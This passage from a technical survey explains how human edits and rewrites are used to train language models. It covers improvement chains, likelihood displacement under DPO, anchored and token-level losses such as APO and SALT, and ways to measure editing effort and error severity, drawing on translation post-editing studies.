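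The researchers also compared the reward model's scores with professional writers' judgments. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find and rewrite faults in a draft, then generated 20 edits of each of 100 drafts. Nine writers ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit that the reward model scored highest. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. The writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time overall and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than one point. When the scores differed by at most half a point, a writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time. A developer could therefore use the model to choose between texts whose scores differ widely, but a small difference is weak evidence of which text writers would prefer.

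Edited machine drafts don't show a model what excellent writing looks like, so before comparing chat models with award-winning authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues added human writing to the training data. They used 100 paragraphs by such authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by creative writing students, each scored 7.5. They explain that without these examples, the model wouldn't have learned to reward better human writing.

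### Comments from people, rewriting by the model

Someone who edits a paragraph has to find each fault and write something better. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) left the writing to the model. GPT-4.1 wrote demanding questions about restaurant and other reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote two answers to each question.

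Four annotators then read both answers and highlighted passages they liked or disliked. For each passage, they ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy" or "It lacks depth or useful detail" from a prepared list, and could add their own. They also chose the better answer. On average, they marked 0.5 passages they liked and 4.7 they disliked in each answer.

The same Llama model then received its answer, all of that annotator's comments and the source document. It had to fix one disliked passage at a time, from left to right, and write out the whole answer after each fix. It could change nearby words to keep the text coherent. The researchers used edit distance to find steps that changed several places at once, and had the model redo those sequences. In one example, the answer analysed a disappointed review of a nacho restaurant. The edits removed a sentence announcing the analysis and expanded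 a thin remark about toppings into an explanation of why each chip should be well covered.

Each sequence of versions is an *improvement chain*, and each two neighbouring versions form a preference pair that differs by one correction. If the annotator disliked four passages, the chain is a⁰, a¹, a², a³, a⁴ and gives four pairs, (a⁰, a¹) to (a³, a⁴). The 277 chains gave 1,303 pairs. The full rewrite, a⁴ in this example, includes every correction. The model wrote this rewrite, so the experiment doesn't test rewriting by people.

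To find out which type of pair worked best for training, CH-Wang and colleagues trained a copy of Llama on each type and had people compare the copies' answers to 40 new questions. They converted the results to Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%. GPT-4 also judged answers to 138 questions.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|
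| none (the starting model) | 1383 | 1355 |
| full rewrites as SFT targets | 1377 | 1353 |
| choices between two answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| original and first correction only | 1525 | 1435 |
| original and full rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| neighbouring steps, cut down to 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| neighbouring steps, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

With human judges, training on every step of the chains beat training on choices between two answers by 169 points, equivalent to winning about 73% of comparisons. The size of that lead is uncertain because there were only 263 human comparisons, and the 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points. Training on every step also led by a wide margin with the model judge.

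The advantage over full rewrites is much weaker. The 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons and isn't statistically significant with either kind of judge. Full rewrites are also simpler to produce, because the model could write the final version in one go. Using 277 neighbouring steps worked about as well as using all of them, so the number of pairs wasn't the most important factor.

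The comparison with choices between two answers isn't perfectly even, because every other preference method began with SFT on the full rewrites. This probably doesn't explain the gap, since SFT alone didn't improve the model. The training losses also differed, because the researchers tried four for each type of data and kept the one that did best on separate questions. DPO worked best for the choices, but the rewritten pairs needed a variant designed for nearly identical texts, because ordinary DPO sometimes broke the model when it trained on the small steps.

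CH-Wang and colleagues point out that an intermediate version can be worse than the one before it, for example if a corrected paragraph no longer matches the style of the rest. They also don't know whether the method would help models much stronger than the 8-billion-parameter one they used.

### Who should do the rewriting?

Chakrabarty and colleagues used LAMP to compare rewriting by people and by models. Three writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs: the original, one edited by another writer, and one edited by the model that had written the original. For half of the paragraphs, the model rewrote passages that a writer had already marked as faulty. For the other half, the model also had to find the faults.

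The writers' versions ranked first 65% of the time, with an average rank of about 1.5, while the unedited originals averaged about 2.5. The models' versions averaged 1.99 whether or not a person had pointed out the faults, so the researchers concluded that the models' weakness was in rewriting. The models were good at simplifying ornate sentences but worse at clichés, which they replaced with plain words, while writers tended to find something new.

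Marking faults doesn't necessarily save much time either. The writers typically took three hours to edit 25 paragraphs and earned $100, or $4 a paragraph. CH-Wang and colleagues give annotation times but not pay. The table shows the time per fault that people corrected or marked.

| Task | Time | Faults | Time per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| a writer edits one LAMP paragraph | 432 seconds | 7.6 | 57 seconds |
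| an annotator chooses between two answers | 419 seconds | none marked | |
| an annotator marks both answers and chooses | 455 seconds | 9.4 | 48 seconds |

Kreutzer and colleagues found that marking errors in a translated sentence took a fifth of the time of correcting them. The gap in the table is much smaller, probably because CH-Wang's annotators spent most of their time reading long answers to difficult questions, while the LAMP writers had only a paragraph to read. The two projects used different texts and people, so the comparison is rough. The 9% difference between choosing an answer and choosing one while also marking faults is more reliable, because both figures come from the same project. An annotator who has read both answers closely enough to choose between them can mark the faults in little extra time.

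Better text isn't always better training data, because a model may be unable to imitate a professional's sentence. CH-Wang and colleagues hope that fine-tuning can teach a model to produce text like its own rewrites. But a model's rewrites can also preserve the habits that people wanted to remove. If all three chat models use the same stock phrases, a revision by one of them may swap one stock phrase for another. None of these projects trained one copy of a model on people's rewrites and another on guided revisions of the same drafts, an experiment that would settle which is the better training data.

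Companies vary in how much they disclose about their use of edits. Meta let its annotators either rewrite an answer or ask the model to do it, but didn't report which worked better. In 2025 NVIDIA released its feedback, its edits and the models trained on them for anyone to use, and researchers at Salesforce and Microsoft released the writing-quality reward models. In 2026 Amazon's researchers described how they reuse old corrections in their translation service. These publications don't give the share of edited answers in a general chat model's training data, so it remains unknown how much editing went into the assistants people use.

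## Why can small edits mislead preference training?

CH-Wang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO sometimes broke a model when they trained it on pairs that differed by a single correction. Edit logs contain many such pairs, because people usually keep most of a draft they edit. Yao and colleagues collected corrections from doctors and scribes, who changed only about 6% of the tokens. Even after such a small edit, the model may assign the edited version a very low probability, because a person wrote part of it.

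### What remains after the shared words cancel

In the date change, from "Friday" to "Thursday", the shared opening "Please send the report by" cancels when DPO compares the two texts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \approx \log \pi_\theta(\text{Thursday} \mid x, \text{opening}) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{Friday} \mid x, \text{opening}).$$

The formula leaves out the full stop because it is nearly certain after either day. The loss would not change if training made the model a hundred times less likely to write the opening.

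Unchanged words after the edit don't cancel exactly, because the model predicts them from different preceding text. Suppose a clinician corrects a date in the second line of a long note. DPO raises the probability of every later word after the right date and lowers the probability of the same words after the wrong one. In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, a study of simulated corrections to clinical summaries, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason DPO may suit small edits badly.

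The loss also compares each text's probability with its own starting value. Suppose the model initially gives Friday a probability of 0.9 and Thursday 0.001, and training lowers Friday to 0.45 and raises Thursday to 0.01. Thursday's probability relative to Friday's has risen by a factor of 20, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.55, but the model is still 45 times more likely to write Friday. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, saw the same pattern when they trained a model on revisions of its own answers. The revisions became more likely relative to the originals, but the originals remained more likely overall.

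### Where the lost probability goes

DPO's loss falls when the preferred text becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred text's probability *likelihood displacement*. The lost probability can move to a text that nobody wanted.

To choose the next token, a language model computes a hidden vector h that summarises the text so far and multiplies it by each token's vector W. A higher product means a higher probability. Suppose, for example, that there are only three days, and the second number in each day's vector measures how early in the week it falls. Training on the date change moves h in the direction W(Thursday) − W(Friday), which is (0, 1). The table shows what happens if h moves from (1, −1) to (1, 1) and the token vectors stay fixed.

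| Day | W | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | (2, 0) | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Thursday | (2, 1) | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Monday | (2, 4) | 0.01 | 0.94 |

Thursday is now more likely than Friday, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.60 with β = 0.1. But the model learned to prefer days earlier than Friday, which favors Monday even more than Thursday. Thursday's probability had risen to 0.33 halfway through the update, so the harm came from continuing to train.

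Razin and colleagues prove a more general version of this. The preferred token loses more probability when its vector is similar to the rejected token's, and when the vectors of other likely tokens point in the direction of the difference between the two. They tested this on real models with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. After SFT on the preferred one-word answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

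| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

When the two answers meant nearly the same thing, some of the probability went to an answer with the opposite meaning. In the last row, the two answers were opposites and the shift in probability was harmless. IPO, which sets a target for the gap between the two answers, gave similar results.

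The damage can be serious with full-length answers too. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers with refusals marked as better. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the training mostly taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Editing an already acceptable draft creates the same kind of pair. For example, a user who polishes a refusal's wording supplies two refusals, one marked as worse.

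### Is a small edit distance the cause?

Pal and colleagues (2024), who introduced the Smaug models, suggested that pairs with a low edit distance relative to their length cause displacement. Razin and colleagues tested this on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They sorted the pairs by similarity, took groups of 512 pairs at five points along the scale and ran DPO on each group separately. Edit distance didn't predict which groups would show displacement, and in almost all of them the preferred answers became more likely.

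A measure based on hidden vectors did predict it. Let s′ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of y′, and s the same sum for y. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = s' \cdot s - \lVert s' \rVert^2.$$

On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, without exception.

These datasets mostly contain separately written answers, so the result doesn't rule out small edits as a cause. Two identical texts have a CHES score of 0, and if s and s′ are equally long vectors, 0 is the highest score possible. The date change shares six of its seven hidden vectors with the draft, so it should score close to 0. A score above 0 usually requires the draft to be longer than the edited version. In current models the product of two hidden vectors is nearly always positive, so every extra token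 in the draft raises the score. By this formula, deleting a sentence is a riskier edit to train on than adding one, although both have the same edit distance. Nobody has tested this prediction on human edits yet.

Discarding high-scoring pairs prevented the fall in refusals and kept refusal rates higher than adding an SFT term did. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, and the benefit disappeared when they kept more than 15%. Filtering an edit log this way would remove most of it, probably starting with the light corrections.

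### Controlling the direction of change

Another remedy is to change the loss so that it matters whether the edited version gains or loses probability. Write r(y) for β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), which starts at 0 and turns negative if the text becomes less likely. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty with weight λ that applies only when the edited version has lost probability:

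$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y') - r(y) - \lambda \max(0, -r(y'))\big).$$

Anchored preference optimisation (APO) is a family of losses in which the developer chooses the direction. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues test two:

$$L_{\text{zero}} = \sigma(r(y)) - \sigma(r(y')), \qquad L_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r(y')) - \sigma(r(y') - r(y)).$$

APO-zero pushes the edited version up and the draft down. APO-down pushes both down, but the draft further. The table compares two outcomes with the same gap, using λ = 1. Lower is better within each column.

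| Outcome | r(y′) | r(y) | DPO | DPO-Positive | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start of training | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| edited version up, draft down | 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| both down | −1 | −3 | 0.13 | 0.31 | −0.22 | −0.61 |

DPO can't tell the two outcomes apart. DPO-Positive and APO-zero favour the one in which the edited version gains, and APO-down favours the other.

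DPO-Positive's penalty can fail on small edits because r(y′) covers the whole text. If the shared opening becomes more likely, that gain can offset a loss on "Thursday", and the penalty never switches on. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues more broadly that the penalty becomes large only when the preferred text is close to impossible. It also reports that the rejected texts still dominate the training, which can push the model towards answers unlike any in the data.

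To use APO, the developer has to know whether the edited texts are better than what the model now writes. If they are, APO-zero is the natural choice. If the model now writes better than that, raising the probability of the edited texts would make the model worse, so APO-down fits better.

### Why small differences help

Two independently written emails may differ in greeting, tone, length and date, so a preference for one doesn't show which difference mattered. If only the date differs, the preference must be due to the date. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that preference data should therefore come from minimal revisions, and they ran an experiment that separates the effect of minimal revision from the effect of the better text's quality.

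They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts. GPT-4-turbo then revised each answer, keeping most of it and improving its clarity, correctness and engagement. In one example, the revision kept the answer's outline and corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three. For comparison, they had GPT-4-turbo answer the same prompts from scratch. In both datasets the preferred text comes from the stronger model, but only the revisions stay close to the original. Two further datasets used ordinary choices between answers. In one, both answers came from Llama, and in the other, they came from various models that were mostly weaker than Llama.

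They trained Llama for 18 passes through each dataset and measured its accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The table gives the average change in percentage points over the 18 saved models. The scores typically varied by one or two points within a run and by about five in the worst case.

| Preference pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision | −1.7 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
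| Llama's answer and a separate, stronger answer | −6.9 | −2.7 | −12.5 |
| two of Llama's answers | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| two answers from other models | −0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

With every loss, training on the revisions gave a better result than training on separate answers from the same strong model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that a contrastive loss trains the model on any difference between the two texts, and many differences in the separate answers had nothing to do with quality. Training on the revisions with DPO still made Llama worse, so the small differences improved the model only when the loss also controlled the direction of change.

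The best saved model gained 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. That figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the model by its score on the same benchmark. On AlpacaEval, where a model is the judge, training on choices between two of Llama's own answers gave the largest gain.

The revisions were also much larger than the edits most people make. An answer and its revision shared only 43% of their distinct tokens, and turning one into the other took about 1,100 single-character changes. The experiment supports focused revisions, but it doesn't show how DPO or APO would handle a log of one-word corrections.

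### Training only on what changed

Yao and colleagues avoid the whole-text comparison by marking each token as kept, removed or added, a method they call sequence alignment (un)likelihood training (SALT). Let K be the draft's kept tokens and R its removed ones. Their software didn't log keystrokes, so an alignment algorithm works out afterwards which tokens correspond. With p(y_t) for the probability that the model gives to token t after the tokens before it, the loss is

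$$L_{\text{SALT}} = -\sum_{t \in K} \log p(y_t) - w\sum_{t \in R} \log\big(1 - p(y_t)\big) - \sum_{t} \log p(y'_t).$$

The last sum is ordinary SFT on the edited version, so it raises the probability of both the kept and the added tokens, and no term in the loss pushes the kept ones down. In the date change, it raises "Please send the report by", which is in both texts and which DPO would leave alone. The middle term, called an unlikelihood loss, lowers the probability of "Friday". With w = 1, it contributes 0.92 to the loss if "Friday" has a probability of 0.6, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01. The push therefore fades once the token is rare, whereas the negative weights that Kreutzer and colleagues put on marked tokens keep rewarding the model for making them rarer.

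The clinical test was small. It used 70 notes that seven physicians' practices had edited, split into 1,279 short summaries, to train T5-small, a tiny model by current standards. Yao and colleagues measured how much the model's summaries overlapped with reference texts in words (ROUGE-1) and in medical terms. Training on new material can make a model forget what it knew, so they scored it on both new edited notes and the older data it had first learned from. Replay, a common remedy for forgetting, mixes some of the old data back in. For replay with SALT, they treated the reference summaries in the old data as if they were edits of the model's own drafts.

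| Further training | Edited notes, ROUGE-1 | Edited notes, medical terms | Older data, ROUGE-1 | Older data, medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 36.1 | 49.0 |
| SFT on edited versions | 57.8 | 61.0 | 34.3 | 46.5 |
| SALT | 58.4 | 62.1 | 34.8 | 47.1 |
| SFT with replay | 59.6 | 62.5 | 35.6 | 48.3 |
| SALT with replay, also using SALT | 60.4 | 63.4 | 36.3 | 48.7 |

Using the drafts added 0.6 points of ROUGE-1 on the edited notes, though the 95% confidence intervals of SFT and SALT overlap slightly. Replay added three times as much. Combining the drafts with replay worked best and nearly removed the forgetting.

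Yao and colleagues also compared SALT with DPO, using GPT-2 on the same edits. SALT reached a ROUGE-1 of 39.4, compared with 38.1 for SFT and 37.9 for the better DPO run. With SALT, the edited version gained more from training than the draft did in 59% of test pairs, even though SALT's loss never compares the two texts directly. The share was 48% with the same DPO run and 37% with SFT. A larger β raised DPO's share to 53% but lowered its ROUGE-1 to 37.2.

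Yao and colleagues had no edits for news articles, so they used the published reference summaries instead. On CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 rose from 36.4 to 37.0 with SFT on extra examples and to 37.6 with SALT. When they moved the model to XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries, SALT scored 27.0 there and SFT 26.6, but the score on CNN/Daily Mail fell from 36.2 to 28.6 with SALT and to 26.0 with SFT. Replay with SALT raised it to 37.7.

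Token alignment becomes unreliable when these substitutes differ greatly from the model's drafts. In the clinical data, reference summaries differed from the drafts in about 46% of tokens, so many apparent removals were just different wordings. Yao and colleagues therefore penalised only runs of two or more removed tokens and dropped the pairs that differed most, which removed a fifth of the data.

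Mishra and colleagues found a similar limit. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 insert errors into good hospital discharge summaries, then trained smaller models to prefer the originals. GPT-4 made small changes, while GPT-3.5 often rewrote whole sentences. With GPT-4's changes, SALT beat DPO on every automatic measure for both GPT-2 and Llama 2. With GPT-3.5's changes, DPO was often ahead. Two medical students also compared each trained model with its SFT version on 50 summaries. With GPT-4's changes, they preferred the SALT-trained Llama 2 to its SFT version 74% of the time, against 60% for the DPO-trained one. For GPT-2, the figures were 72% for SALT and 78% for DPO. The samples are too small to settle that disagreement.

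Berger and colleagues also describe an earlier method of theirs that keeps the comparison up to date by having the model retranslate every source sentence on each pass through the data. The method compares each new translation word by word with the stored post-edit and gives a negative weight to tokens that the post-edit lacks. The rejected words are always ones that the current model would write, but a valid synonym also counts as an error.

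Recent work offers little direct evidence on which remedy suits human edits. In 2026, Dhaipule and colleagues tried DPO, APO-down and a token-level form of DPO on Amazon's post-edits, which corrected an older system's drafts. Each method left the model performing about as it had before training, until they combined such mechanisms. SALT has the most direct support for small corrections to the current model's own output, but only in studies from 2023 and 2024, on models of at most 7 billion parameters. None of these studies compares SALT with DPO-Positive or APO-zero.

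## What do the size and kind of an edit say about how much it mattered?

By edit distance, the polite rewrite of the example email is three times as large as the date change, although the wrong deadline could do more harm. Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating post-editing effort*, show the same problem with two machine translations. One reads "Do buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" because the system dropped the word "not". It gives the reader the opposite of the intended advice, but a single insertion fixes it. The other, "Six-hours battery, 30 minutes to full charge last", is clumsy but understandable, and fixing it takes at least five edits.

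Four quantities are easy to confuse here:

- the amount of text that changed, which edit distance counts;
- the effort that the change cost the editor;
- the seriousness of the fault, meaning the harm it would have done if nobody had corrected it;
- the strength of the preference, meaning how much more the editor wants the edited version than the draft.

Comparing a draft with its edited version directly measures only how much text changed. How serious a problem is can also differ from how strongly the editor feels about it. For example, a manager who hates exclamation marks may delete every one, even though they wouldn't have harmed any reader.

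### Time, typing and thought

In a 2001 study of post-editing, the translation researcher Krings divided effort into three parts. Temporal effort is the time a correction takes. Technical effort is the physical work of inserting, deleting and moving words. Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to notice an error and plan its correction. Koponen (2016), in *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?*, explains that technical and cognitive effort together produce temporal effort.

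Researchers can't measure cognitive effort directly, so they rely on indirect signs such as pauses between keystrokes. Nunes Vieira (2017), in *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation*, tracked the eye movements of 19 people as they corrected French–English news translations and had them rate their mental effort after each sentence. Nine others thought aloud while correcting the same texts. Effort was higher where people were thinking about vocabulary and grammar, but it was not linked to thoughts about how readers would use the text, so even cognitive effort is a poor guide to the consequences of an error.

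Edit distance doesn't measure the time an editor spends working out what to change. A user may spend two minutes looking for a meeting in a calendar, then a few seconds typing "Thursday" over "Friday". Edit distance is also only a rough measure of the typing, because it compares two finished texts and misses anything the editor wrote and then deleted.

### How well does edit distance predict time?

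Scarton and colleagues had five professional translators correct the same 1,047 English–Spanish segments in a program that logged time and keystrokes. They ranked the segments by seconds per word and compared this ranking with those from other measures, using a rank correlation where 1 means identical rankings. For individual translators, the correlation with time was 0.58 to 0.71 for HTER and slightly higher, 0.63 to 0.75, for keystrokes per character. With the five translators averaged, it was 0.69 for HTER, 0.52 for people's ratings of the translations, and 0.30 for TER against an independent reference.

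These correlations are moderate, but one person's editing time also predicts another's only roughly. Scarton and colleagues compared each translator's seconds per word with the average of the other four and found a correlation of about 0.6. For four of the five translators, HTER predicted the others' time almost as well as the translator's own time did.

Individual differences matter even more in *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity* (Sanchez-Torron and Koehn, 2016). The researchers built nine English–Spanish systems of decreasing quality by repeatedly halving the training data, and nine professional translators corrected the output to publishable quality. Each translator edited a similar amount of text from every system. Each extra BLEU point saved about 0.16 seconds per word, or 3–4% of the editing time. From the best system to the worst, HTER rose from 41% to 50% and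 editing time rose from 4.1 to 5.0 seconds per word.

In the published averages, the correlation between HTER and time is 0.87 across the nine systems but only 0.21 across the nine translators. Two translators had almost the same HTER, 50% and 51%, but one took 3.0 seconds per word and the other 6.3. The slower one made more than twice as many insertions and deletions on the way to the final text. The slowest translator had the third-lowest HTER and left the editing window over 100 times per text, probably to look things up.

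Gao and colleagues use edit distance to measure the user's effort, assuming that more changes take more effort. This is reasonable for averages over many drafts and users, but much less reliable for judging whether one user worked harder than another.

Even on average, the size of an edit was a weaker guide to editing time with neural systems. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had 15 professionals correct Czech translations of 99 lines of English text, produced by 13 neural systems. Better systems needed fewer changes but did not clearly save time. Two systems' translations were equally similar to their edited versions (0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical), but one took 4.5 seconds per word to correct and the other took 8.0. Translating from scratch took 6.0 seconds per word, less than correcting the output of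 six of the systems. The post-editors changed an existing human translation least and corrected it fastest.

This study had fewer lines per system than the 2016 one, and several translators shared each system's output, so differences in personal speed may have hidden a modest effect. To handle long pauses, Zouhar and colleagues capped thinking time at 10 seconds per word, and they warn that this choice affects the results. Another explanation they mention is that neural systems produce fluent text even when it is wrong, which makes errors harder to find. A wrong date in a well-written email is hard to spot for the same reason. The editor has to check every plausible detail, and checks that find no error leave no trace in the text.

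### Measuring edits by compression

Ordinary edit distance exaggerates the effort of moving or pasting text, and TER's shifts correct this only for moved phrases. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (Devatine and Abraham, 2024) proposes a distance that also counts copying as a small edit.

It uses the Lempel–Ziv algorithm (LZ77), a method of file compression. The algorithm reads a text from left to right and splits it into phrases, each one the longest run that has already occurred earlier. A symbol that has not occurred before is a phrase of its own. If LZ counts the phrases and # is a separator, the distance is

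$$d(y \to y') = LZ(y \,\#\, y') - LZ(y).$$

This measure counts the extra phrases needed to describe the edited version to someone who already has the draft. The algorithm works on characters, but tokens make a simpler illustration. The polite rewrite takes four phrases: "Could", "you", "send the report by Friday" and the question mark. The date change takes three: "Please send the report by", "Thursday" and the full stop. An unchanged copy takes one. These counts leave out the separator, which adds one phrase in every case. The ratio between the two edits falls from 3:1 to 4:3, but the polite rewrite still counts as the larger edit.

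To test the measure, Devatine and Abraham had Claude 3 Sonnet answer 200 French accounting questions. Four accountants then corrected every answer with an expert's answer beside them, producing 800 timed edits. Editing time had a correlation of 0.71 with the compression distance and 0.68 with ordinary edit distance. When the researchers added the expert's answer to the draft, so that sentences pasted from it added little to the compression distance, that measure's correlation with time rose to 0.81. The correlation for ordinary edit distance fell to 0.59, but the comparison is unfair because ordinary edit distance then also counts the deletion of the added text.

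On the translations from Scarton and colleagues' study, ordinary edit distance and the compression distance correlated about equally well with keystrokes (0.82 to 0.91) and with editing time (0.55 to 0.73). On segments not used for fitting, edit distance explained 29% of the variation in time and the compression distance 22%, although the paper's discussion describes the compression distance as the better predictor. The translators' software did not support moving blocks of text, so the compression distance had little advantage. It is more useful for office documents, where people paste whole paragraphs.

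Devatine and Abraham also report that TER predicts editing time poorly, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.38 on the same translations. Much of this is probably due to sentence length, because they compare TER, which divides edits by length, with the total time for a segment, and long segments take longer. Scarton and colleagues also divided time by length and found a much closer relationship.

### Sorting edits by purpose

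Two edits of the same size can also take different amounts of effort, depending on their kind. According to Koponen's survey, sentences that are quick to edit mostly need changes to word forms or simple substitutions. Slow ones more often need a new word order, a word from a different part of speech, or a correction to a mistranslated idiom.

*Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) offers a general classification of edits. Its dataset, IteraTeR, contains successive versions of paper abstracts, Wikipedia articles and Wikinews reports. People sorted 4,018 of the edits by purpose, and the researchers trained a classifier to sort the rest.

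| Purpose | What the edit does | Share of edits | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clarity | makes the text more concise, formal or readable | 39.9% | 0.69 |
| fluency | corrects grammar | 23.4% | 0.80 |
| meaning changed | updates or adds information | 22.3% | 0.53 |
| coherence | improves the links between statements | 9.8% | 0.32 |
| style | changes tone, emotion or voice | 3.2% | 0.13 |
| other | anything else | 1.4% | |

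The date change belongs under "meaning changed", where Du and colleagues' own example is a corrected percentage. The polite rewrite belongs under "style" because it changes the tone. Those are two of the three classes on which the classifier performs worst. It found only 7% of the style edits, and more than half of the edits it labelled as changes of meaning were something else. This is partly because the training data contains few style edits, but people found the task hard too. Agreement between annotators was 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.50 after linguists relabelled the edits that had no majority label. Even then, the three annotators were not unanimous on 64% of the clarity edits.

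The classes also don't show whether the draft was flawed. A Wikipedia editor who updates a population figure changes the meaning of a sentence that was correct when someone wrote it. IteraTeR has no class for layout changes because it covers formal texts written by people, although users of writing assistants often turn paragraphs into bullet points or the reverse.

### Weighing errors by severity

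Translation companies need to know whether an error matters, so they grade errors as well as sorting them. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework for doing this. Reviewers mark each error, assign it to a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and give it a severity. Sanchez-Torron and Koehn used a version in which a minor error has a weight of 1, a major one 5 and a critical one 10, a scale they took from an older industry standard. The score of a sentence is

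$$100 - 100 \times \frac{\text{minor} + 5 \times \text{major} + 10 \times \text{critical}}{\text{number of words}}.$$

The example draft has six words. If a reviewer marks only the tone, as a minor style error, the draft scores 83. If the reviewer instead marks only the date, as a major error, it scores 17. The formula has no minimum score, so a single critical error in a draft this short would bring the score down to −67.

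Zouhar and colleagues gave their reviewers a scale of 0 (neutral), 1 (minor), 2 (major) and 3 (critical). The table compares the two edits under all these schemes, assuming that a reviewer rates the tone edit minor and the date edit major.

| Measure | Polite rewrite | Date change |
|---|---|---|
| edit distance | 3 | 1 |
| edit distance divided by the length of the draft | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| compression distance in tokens, without the separator | 4 | 3 |
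| purpose in IteraTeR | style | meaning changed |
| severity weight used by Sanchez-Torron and Koehn | 1 | 5 |
| severity on the scale of Zouhar and colleagues | 1 | 2 |

Both severity scales rate the wrong date as worse than the tone, the reverse of the order edit distance gives, but one makes it five times as bad and the other only twice as bad. A major error is worse than a minor one by definition, but the numbers assigned to them are a convention. The grade also depends on the reviewer's instructions. Zouhar and colleagues told reviewers to correct only true errors and leave matters of taste alone, and under that rule a reviewer would not make the polite rewrite.

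Their results include a real case in which ranking two texts by the size of the corrections gives the opposite order from ranking them by the severity of the errors. Besides post-edited texts, the reviewers received the unedited output of one strong system and an unedited human translation, without knowing which was which. They changed less of the machine's text (its similarity to the final version was 0.92, against 0.87 for the human translation), but the errors they marked in it had a higher total severity per sentence (0.83 against 0.59).

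The purpose of an edit gives some information about how severe the error was. In Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's study, the minor errors that remained after post-editing were split about evenly between language and meaning, while almost all the major ones were errors of meaning, mostly mistranslations. A developer could therefore use the class of an edit as a rough substitute for the error's severity, if the classes were reliable.

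### Telling the model how much an edit mattered

Ordinary DPO treats the two example edits as equally important, since each is a pair with a winner. The easiest way to change this is to multiply each pair's loss by a weight. A pair with a weight of 5 then has the same influence as five unweighted copies of it.

Another way is to require a larger gap between the two texts when the preference is stronger. This needs a measure of strength, and some developers ask for one. When annotators compared outputs for Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, they also chose how much better the winner was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". A reward model can use such an answer as a margin m in its loss,

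$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - m\big),$$

so that it has to score the winner well above the loser when the annotator was emphatic, and only slightly above it when the annotator barely had a preference.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, carry the idea over to DPO. With r(y) again standing for β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), their loss is

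$$L_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y') - r(y) - \Delta\big), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y') - \text{score}(y)\big).$$

The offset Δ grows with the difference in quality between the two texts, f is any increasing function, and α sets how much the difference counts. When α = 0, the loss is ordinary DPO. Amini and colleagues justify the formula by adding random Gumbel noise to each text's reward. The Bradley–Terry probability is then the chance that the preferred text has the higher noisy reward, and the new formula gives the chance that its noisy reward is higher by more than Δ.

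Weights and offsets have different effects late in training. The pull on a pair is the rate at which the loss falls as the gap r(y′) − r(y) grows. At a gap of 6, the pull is 0.012 for a pair with a weight of 5 and 0.27 for a pair with an offset of 5. Both make the model learn a pair faster, but an offset also makes it keep learning for longer. With small edits, this continued learning raises the risk of likelihood displacement, as when Monday overtook Thursday in the earlier example.

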